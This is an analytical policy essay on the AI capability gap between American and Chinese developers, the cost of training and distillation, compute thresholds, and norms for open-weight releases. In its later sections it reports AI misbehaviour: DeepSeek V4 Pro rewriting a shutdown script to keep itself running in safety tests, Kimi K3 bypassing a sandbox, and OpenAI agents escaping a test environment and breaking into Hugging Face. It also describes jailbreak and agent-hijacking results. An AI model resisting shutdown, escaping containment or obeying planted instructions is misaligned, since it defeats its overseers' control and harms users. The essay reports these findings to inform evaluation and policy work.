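- David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June that the American lead was six to nine months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported the figure without a method behind it.

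Most of these estimates put the lag in the first half of 2026 at four to nine months. They disagree partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests anyone can download, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, sometimes unintentionally because its questions appear in their training data.

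Several widely quoted figures for the gap between American and Chinese models are percentages, which are harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global (2026), and counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Later that month, the best Chinese model was 21% below the leader on the new Artificial Analysis index.

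When two models score close to the maximum, a small difference in their scores can mean a large difference in how often they make mistakes. If one model answers 97% of questions correctly and another answers 95%, their scores differ by about 2%, but the weaker model makes five mistakes for every three the stronger one makes. On a long job, those mistakes accumulate.

The gap seems to have widened since the summer. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that it could reach nine months. The causes Ahmed named include export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

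### Why equal scores can overstate equality

Kimi K3 is the best case for checking what a high score means, because it came so close to the top. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later, the British and American governments published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

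In one of their tests, each model had to turn known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two most reliable models finished six and seven times.

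UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. They tested only hacking and did not estimate the gap in months, so the results don't show how far behind Kimi K3 was in general. But the results fit a wider pattern in which followers come closer to the leaders on short, well-defined questions than on long tasks. AISI had already found a longer gap on simulated networks than on narrow hacking exercises. Huxiu reported that when Artificial Analysis added a test of autonomous scientific research in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

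Chinese models used to be much cheaper for a given score, but that is no longer always true. Huxiu put the average cost per task at $5.08 for Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which scored 42, and $1.01 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57.

Other evidence suggests that more companies can now build models near the frontier. Cloutier and colleagues, who were dismissive of R1, judged that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. In August, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Gul notes that within a year of its launch, Xiaomi's MiMo series reached nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there partly reflects price, but people wouldn't keep paying for models that couldn't do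 the work.

All these comparisons leave out models that nobody outside the developer can use. Suppose an American company finishes a model and tests it for three months before releasing it. Four months after the release, a Chinese rival finishes an equally good model and publishes it at once. The public record shows a gap of four months, but the real gap is seven. Government intervention can lengthen the delay before release. Axios reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chinese companies may have private models too, as the security expert Alex Stamos told Axios. But the leading American companies have far more computing power for building unreleased models, so the public figures probably understate their lead.

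### Which companies have dropped out?

Some companies have stopped trying to build frontier models. By the time Inflection AI signed the Seoul commitments, Microsoft had hired its chief executive and most of its staff. Later that year, its new chief executive said the company had stopped competing to build next-generation models. Character.AI, an American chatbot company, stopped training large models after Google hired its founders in August 2024. In China, 01.AI abandoned the largest training runs in early 2025 and turned to applications, some built on DeepSeek's models.

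Inflection is the only one of the 16 original Seoul signatories that clearly left the frontier. Others, such as IBM, Cohere and Naver, still train models but have concentrated on business customers or their home language, so they had little frontier position to give up. Only six of the 16 came within ten points of the lead on the Artificial Analysis index at some time in 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Alibaba were also near the frontier by then, but they were not on the original Seoul list.

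Companies fall behind much more often than they quit. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 ranked first on Epoch's scale for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. A company that releases nothing for half a year can drop out of the leading group without losing any researchers, then return with its next model.

### Has "few" become "many"?

Ten companies, five American and five Chinese, came within about ten points of the lead during 2026. Six of them are signatories on the Seoul list and four are missing from it. Ten is somewhat more than the four companies the White House considered to be at the forefront in May 2023, but only three of the ten were still that close at the end of 2026. Gul counts "dozens" of Chinese companies with competitive models, but by a much looser standard. According to Huxiu, the latest models from Tencent, Xiaomi and DeepSeek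 were all outside the world's top 20 in December.

A norm about the newest dangers still needs to cover only a few developers. Four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated network attack before Kimi K3 did, so a government could have had early warning of that ability by watching a few companies.

The number of companies above any *fixed* level of ability, by contrast, keeps rising even when the leaders pull away. Governments began asking for pledges when GPT-4 was the best model. On Epoch AI's scale, even Mistral Medium 3, a French model from 2025 that was never close to the frontier, scores 135 to GPT-4's 126. At least ten companies have now passed GPT-4, and every danger that first appears in a frontier model will probably spread in the same way. In the unilateralist's curse calculation, if each developer has a 5% chance of making a harmful release, the chance that at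 least one does so rises from 14% with three developers to 40% with ten.

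## How much has cheaper training lowered the cost of entry?

Cheaper training has made it much easier to match a model that is a year or two old, but staying near the frontier is still expensive. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, while Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost $100 million or more. But two other Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent well over $100 million a year on computing for research, and OpenAI spent about $5 billion.

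### What DeepSeek's figures count

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training the model at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this well-known figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 each, so it is an estimate and not a record of what the company paid. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Nearly all of the GPU-hours went to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Post-training, which turns the result into a useful assistant, took 5,000.

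DeepSeek said that its reported training cost for V3 leaves out earlier research and experiments with algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s in less than two months. Renting that cluster for a year at the same rate would cost about $36 million, and a developer also needs chips during the other ten months to work out what to train. The final run went smoothly, so the failures missing from the total happened before it. The total also excludes the cost of developing an early R1-series model, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

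In September 2025 DeepSeek published a second figure, $294,000 for R1. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that this covers a run on 512 H800s and excludes the cost of V3. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 would buy about 12 days on those chips. R1 was therefore a cheap addition to a model DeepSeek already had, and a company starting from nothing would have to pay for the base model first. The Decoder found outside estimates of V3's full cost ranging from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

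Documents that MiniMax and Z.ai filed before going public in Hong Kong in January 2026 give a better idea of the total cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026) used them in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and found that final training runs took about 23% of MiniMax's spending on research computing and 12% of Z.ai's. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was about 10%. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, it spent between $25 million and $58 million on research computing for V3. This is a rough estimate because the shares have wide error bars and cover a year of releases rather than one model.

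The totals matter more than the shares for anyone thinking of entering the industry. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. Those are large sums for a start-up, but OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai.

### Better algorithms and better data

V3 was still very cheap for what it could do. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and V3 performed as well or better with an eleventh of the GPU-hours. Much of the saving came from its mixture-of-experts design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or numerical weights, but uses only 37 billion of them on any one piece of text, while Llama uses all 405 billion every time. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process.

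Developers had been finding savings like these for years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall to about a sixth in 21 months. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and took about a sixth of its training compute. V3 was also the better model, so DeepSeek beat the trend somewhat. But anyone who read the paper when it appeared in March 2024 could have expected some developer to produce a model like V3 fairly soon.

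The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain because few developers publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks go out of date before anyone can follow a trend on them for long. Epoch AI collected estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its high figure by tracking only the models that reached each score with the least compute. Companies' own claims can be more modest. Moonshot, quoted by SemiAnalysis, says Kimi K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, a model from the previous year.

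Small developers also probably do not get the full benefit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known inventions from small models to measure how much compute each saved. Earlier work had estimated a total saving of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they could account for less than a hundredfold. Most of the remainder seems to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its advantage grows with the size of the training run. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older design at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times at reaching a better one. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than smaller ones.

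They had to extrapolate a long way, since their largest models had under 30 million parameters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern: researchers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because their employers were doing huge training runs. In that case, a developer short of chips might find different methods. DeepSeek may already be doing so. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new base model performs about as well as V4 Pro's, while using at most 16 billion parameters at a time instead of 49 billion. DeepSeek partly credits better selection of training data, and Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress.

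### Distillation

A developer can also save money through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of one that someone else paid to develop. DeepSeek trained some of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, while V3's pre-training took 14.8 trillion.

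Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold. The saving can be far larger on a single narrow test. But a several-fold saving isn't enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute, and the leading companies can keep their best models away from developers who want to copy them.

Leading American developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling another developer's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running "industrial-scale campaigns" against its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that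 DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest outputs. Just Security concluded that engineering alone did not explain China's gains in efficiency.

The three companies do not appear to have published a detailed answer to Anthropic. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers said that R1's success had not depended on training on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They accepted that the base model had learned from the web, which contains plenty of text generated by other companies' models. That reply covers only R1, and nobody outside DeepSeek can check it fully without the training data.

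Anthropic's numbers suggest that distillation mattered more to some of the accused companies than to others. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* attributes about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax's exchanges could have yielded 100 billion tokens. If DeepSeek's were as long, they came to a little over 1 billion tokens, less than was needed to distil R1. DeepSeek may have taken more that Anthropic didn't catch, or taken data from OpenAI. Distillation explains at most some of how well V3 performed after training. It can't explain why V3 needed so few GPU-hours per trillion tokens of text, because that depends on the model's design.

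### More training on an existing base

In August 2026 Z.ai showed how far a developer can go without a new base model. GLM-5.3 used the same base as GLM-5.2 had two months earlier, and the company wrote, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis in the specialist newsletter Interconnects, the model beat Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with about a quarter as many parameters, and beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some.

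Post-training of this kind relies mostly on reinforcement learning. The developer builds thousands of practice tasks, such as a broken program with a test that passes once the program works. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. Interconnects argues that distillation was not the main reason for GLM-5.3's scores, because a company can't copy practice tasks, or the software that runs them at scale, from a rival's answers. A company can buy the tasks, though, and American data companies reportedly sell them to Chinese developers.

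The same analysis gives two other explanations, both unrelated to cost. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Z.ai also concentrates on coding and leaves out images, so GLM-5.3 is likely to be narrower than the models it beat.

This route lowers the cost of entry most, because anyone can download V3 and use it as the base model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning, the lighter kind of post-training, at typically less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Z.ai's method uses more than that, since the company reported adding compute as well as tasks. Even so, a newcomer that starts from another developer's base model avoids pre-training, the most expensive single run.

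### Why the richest developers gain too

The leading companies can use most of the same savings. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) worked out the consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, more than a year before V3. Each year, as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a given training compute budget buys more performance. This has two results. Under the *access effect*, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Under the *performance effect*, the developer with the biggest budget can surpass its own earlier performance.

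Pilz and colleagues illustrated wider access with an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They expected the largest investor to reach a dangerous capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals. By the time the others reach it, the leader has developed capabilities that nobody else has. Pilz and colleagues noted that the leader loses this advantage where extra performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, for instance, so there is little room to do better than competitors. They also expected leaders to widen the gap by raising their budgets, unless the leaders published their model weights and let everyone else avoid the investment.

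Much depends on budgets, as a simple example shows. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, while the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives for the period since 2020. A follower starts with the same algorithms and a tenth of the leader's compute.

- If the follower's compute never grows, it matches the leader's original model after 2.1 years. By then the leader has 290 times as much compute as the follower.
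- If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, its effective compute rises 15-fold a year, and it matches the original model after about ten months.
- If distillation also shrinks the follower's effective disadvantage from tenfold to threefold, it needs about five months.

Most measurements of the capability gap in early 2026 were between four and nine months, close to the last two cases. The rates are too uncertain for this match to prove much, but it suggests that DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals kept up partly by spending more every year, since efficiency alone would have left them years behind.

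Epoch AI found that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, even though each dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance than the year before. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that spending goes to serving customers rather than training models. In 2025, Anthropic was already spending more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

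Both effects are consistent with the scores of 2026, when ten companies came close to the lead but only three were still close in December. Harder tests and export controls also contributed to that drop, so it can't be attributed to the performance effect alone. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, had already said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Epoch AI says the gap could widen even if the ratio of compute stays the same, because the leaders can use more and better AI systems in their own research.

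### What happens to compute thresholds

Compute thresholds are convenient for lawmakers, because a developer can estimate its training compute before it starts and a regulator doesn't have to test anything. The current figures are:

- **European Union, AI Act:** 10^25 operations, though the European Commission can also designate a model below that level as a systemic risk.
- **California, SB 53:** a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.
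- **New York, RAISE Act:** also 10^26 operations, with a similar revenue test after amendments in 2026. It takes effect in January 2027.

V3 falls below all three thresholds. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the weights. V3 is a mixture of experts, so only its 37 billion active parameters count. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones.

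DeepSeek's next big model came much closer to the European threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. Another 3% from post-training would have put it over the threshold. V4.1 Flash probably took less computation, although its base model is about as good as V4 Pro's. If DeepSeek trained it on as many tokens as V4 Pro, the same formula gives at most 3.2 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than V3.

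If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold drop takes log 10 ÷ log r years. At a threefold rate, that is about 2.1 years. Other estimates of the rate give very different answers:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Whose estimate | Time for a tenfold drop |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Epoch AI, low end | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | Close to Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years |
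| Tenfold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months |

Training GPT-4 took about twice the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Even at the threefold rate, a developer could have matched it with less than 10^25 operations about eight months later, towards the end of 2023 and before the Act entered into force in August 2024.

A fixed threshold also covers too many models over time, because leading developers keep using more compute. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model above 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If a regulator raises the threshold to keep the list short, it will miss models that were trained more efficiently. If it lowers the threshold to catch them, it will have many more developers to supervise. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that limits on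 dangerous training would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. The approach would fail altogether if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

Distillation opens another gap, because the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. To address this, the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million, but later amendments replaced its definitions with ones close to California's. Post-training leaves less of a gap, at least in California, where the total includes compute for any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer adds to an earlier model.

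A model can also become more capable after training if its user lets it work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold laws and found that none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model. It still defends thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. Pilz and colleagues' account supports this limited use, since new dangers should appear first in the largest training runs. The screen is much less useful for developers who reach the same capabilities later. At the threefold rate, a company could match a December 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations by early 2029 using only 10^25, and neither California's threshold nor New York's would cover the new model.

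## What can a norm still do once a model's weights are public?

After a model's weights are published, a norm can still influence how the developer handles its next model, but can do little about copies people have already downloaded. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July. Until the upload, Moonshot could watch for misuse, ban a customer or switch the model off, but afterwards it could do so only for people using its own service.

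### Which promises survive?

| Promise | If only the developer runs the model | Once anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | The developer can correct a missed fault later | The developer cannot correct other people's copies |
| Monitor use | It sees every request | It sees only requests to its own service |
| Block abusive users | It can close their accounts | They can run a copy or find another host |
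| Respond to incidents | It can study its logs and change the model for everyone | It can publish a warning and a new version |
| Withdraw a model | Nobody can use it any more | The copies keep working |
| Let outsiders test the model | They need the developer's permission | They need only enough computing power |

Testing before release is still useful, and it matters more for open models because dangers found later are harder to fix. The developer of a hosted model can add a filter for every user the same day it finds a danger that testers missed, while the developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April one, but anyone who downloaded the April version can go on using it.

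Incidents are harder to handle because the developer has no logs from other people's computers and cannot change their copies. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AISI in August. K3's weights were already public, so any correction from Moonshot would have reached only its own customers and people who chose to download a new version.

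Companies that host open models for others can still exert some control over their use. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Many users will therefore rent access instead, and a host can monitor its customers and close their accounts, just as OpenAI can. Moonshot and Alibaba already ask outside hosts for a share of their revenue, and their licences could in principle require monitoring too. DeepSeek has less leverage because it publishes mostly under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. Licences also won't stop a criminal who has enough chips to run a model privately.

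Access for outside testers is the one promise that open weights make easier to keep. AISI had to wait for the access that developers promised it in 2023, but nobody needs permission to test a model that anyone can download, although by then the results come too late to prevent the model's publication. In July 2026 AISI had run only some of its hacking tests on the hosted version of Kimi K3, and it planned to run the full set as soon as Moonshot published the weights.

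### Safeguards that stay on the server

A hosted model usually has two layers of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and that training is part of the weights. The developer also runs separate programs on its servers, often called guardrails, that check users' messages and the model's answers. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the guardrails.

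The refusals are a poor substitute. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse them easily. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI likewise said that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, measured how much difference guardrails make. DeepSeek commissioned the study and agreed the fee in advance, but Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results without DeepSeek's review. It tested V4 Pro with and without guardrails on hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For comparison, it tested the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

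Some of the tests checked whether the model would let itself be switched off. V4 Pro rewrote the shutdown script to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The weights were the same each time, so someone who downloads V4 Pro and adds no guardrails gets the model that rewrote the script in 40% of cases.

Concordia AI advised caution about this result because V4 Pro often recognised that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so neither figure is an estimate of how often V4 Pro would resist shutdown outside tests. The difference between the two figures is better evidence, provided V4 Pro recognised the test about equally often in both conditions. Concordia also found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, so at present a model that resists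 shutdown probably couldn't do much with the extra time.

Guardrails made a large difference against deliberate misuse too. When testers used jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) and adapted them as they went, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. According to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026), the American research group FAR.AI had already called the model's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas. Concordia tested V4 Pro only through an online interface, so its results don't show how the model would behave after somebody deliberately altered its weights.

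The US agency NIST had published its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* a year earlier, in September 2025. It compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8%.

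CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where an AI agent will read them during its work. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' passwords.

Jailbreaking and hijacking call for different norms once a model's weights are public. Someone who wants help with a crime can alter the model to remove its refusals, so even a model that normally complies with only 8% of malicious requests offers little protection. But the owner of a hijacked agent is the victim, and so has good reason to leave the protection against hijacking in place. A promise to train models against hijacking therefore keeps most of its value after release. In CAISI's 2026 evaluation, GLM-5.2 appeared potentially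 more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated, though it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models.

The 2025 evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to assess Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to seek confirmation elsewhere. Later work by FAR.AI and Concordia provides some, though for a newer DeepSeek model.

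Kimi K3 had weak safeguards even before its weights were public. In their joint assessment of 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write working attacks or break into a simulated network. Moonshot still controlled access to K3 then, so it could have added stronger safeguards. It may have seen little reason to, since anyone who wanted to avoid them could download the weights four days later. The assessment doesn't show how much better American models' safeguards were, because the testers had switched them off.

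Developers could build more of the protection into the weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes designs that resist tampering and methods that erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Critics have found that some of these weaken useful abilities and that others don't withstand determined users. Developers can also leave key information out of the training data. A norm based on measures like these would suit open models better than one based on monitoring, but nobody has yet shown that the measures work well enough to rely on.

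### Why publish weights at all?

Like Chinese developers, some American companies publish weights. Meta did so with Llama 3, and OpenAI did so with gpt-oss, one of the four American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation. A norm against open weights would therefore restrict American companies too, along with every business and university that builds on their models.

Open models have practical benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. A company can adapt one to its work and rely on it for years, because the developer cannot change or take away the company's copy. Stanford HAI found that users liked DeepSeek's R1 and V3 because they were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, and good enough for many purposes, though not the best at every task. Singapore's national AI programme also built a recent model on an open one, Alibaba's Qwen.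 By March 2026, Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Publishing the weights also helps safety researchers. Some research requires direct access to the weights, including part of AISI's work on what happens inside models. Outside researchers can also repeat a developer's tests and check its claims without asking the developer for anything.

Security teams sometimes need a model that will discuss attacks, but a guardrail that blocks questions about malware can't always distinguish them from attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from their test environment broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face told reporters that it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

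Low prices help both defenders and attackers. At list prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but at that price a small charity could afford to test its own defences, and a criminal could afford many more attempts at breaking in.

### Does only the added risk count?

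Defenders of open releases often argue that only a model's marginal risk should count, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. If an attacker can get the same help from a model that is already online, stopping a new release takes that help away from honest users without hindering the attacker.

On this view, the right comparison for Kimi K3 in July 2026 was GLM-5.2, which was then the open model strongest at hacking. K3 scored 32% on the test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On the simulated company network, K3 got six steps further on average. Publishing K3 therefore added to what attackers could already do, but by much less than its scores alone would suggest.

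An attacker also needs skill and computing power. Webster points out that a skilled security team with enormous computing resources had been using Anthropic's Mythos model when the company announced its alarming hacking abilities. Publishing a similar model would matter most to people who have the skill, computers and motive and lack only a better model, and Webster was unsure whether such people exist. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's national security, because most people can't run the largest models at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. That argument covers only China's security, and a ransomware gang could seriously harm a hospital without threatening a state.

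The comparison also allows risk to build up in small steps. Suppose every developer agrees to publish only models that raise attackers' success rate by no more than five percentage points over the best open model available. Each release then becomes the baseline for the next, so six developers following the rule can together raise the rate by 30 points. With more developers, this can happen faster. Comparing each new model with the open models available on a fixed earlier date would show the total increase. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 compares each model with the strongest one anyone can download at the time. Its baseline therefore rises whenever a stronger open model is released.

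In *Red Lines*, a study for CNAS, Remler (2026) rejects relative measures altogether. Remler argues that a Chinese system able to run a hacking campaign on its own threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better, and that rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows. This is sound advice for network defenders, who must withstand whatever systems exist. It is less useful for deciding about a particular release, because blocking a model leaves the threat unchanged if an equally capable one is already free to download.

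A closed model shouldn't count as an existing tool in the same way as an open one. Its developer can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users, so an attacker gets less help from it than its test scores suggest. An open model that only matches last year's best closed model can therefore add a good deal of risk.

### How long do defenders have?

The delay between a closed model and its open equivalent gives defenders time to prepare. A new hacking ability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can choose who uses it. Anthropic initially limited Mythos to organisations it trusted so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. If enough organisations finish before an open model has the same ability, attackers who download that model will find fewer weaknesses to exploit.

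Suppose a bank needs two months to find the flaws in its software and four more to repair them. If the delay is seven months, the top of UK AISI's estimate for hacking skills, the bank finishes a month early. If it is four months, the bottom of the estimate, attackers have two months to use the remaining flaws. Defenders can start this work only when they get access to the closed model, so a bank that Anthropic didn't invite would have had less time than one that it did.

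The estimate comes from past models and may not hold for the next ones. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI said its results could not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

Developers of open models could promise to wait longer between offering a model as a hosted service and publishing its weights. Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3 this way. Kimi K3's eleven-day delay was long enough for two governments to run a few tests and publish a warning, but not for anyone to repair much software. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that developers publish a model only when they have credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks. Waiting works best against dangers that defenders can fix, since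 a few months may be enough to patch a browser but is very little time to prepare for a new pathogen.

### Will Chinese developers keep publishing their best models?

Much of this depends on the Chinese government, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 came out, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next point was about risk awareness, security and control, so Webster disagreed with some observers' conclusion that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Webster concluded that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance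 them.

Officials had already discussed limits in private. Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to talk about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The strictest option discussed was barring public release.

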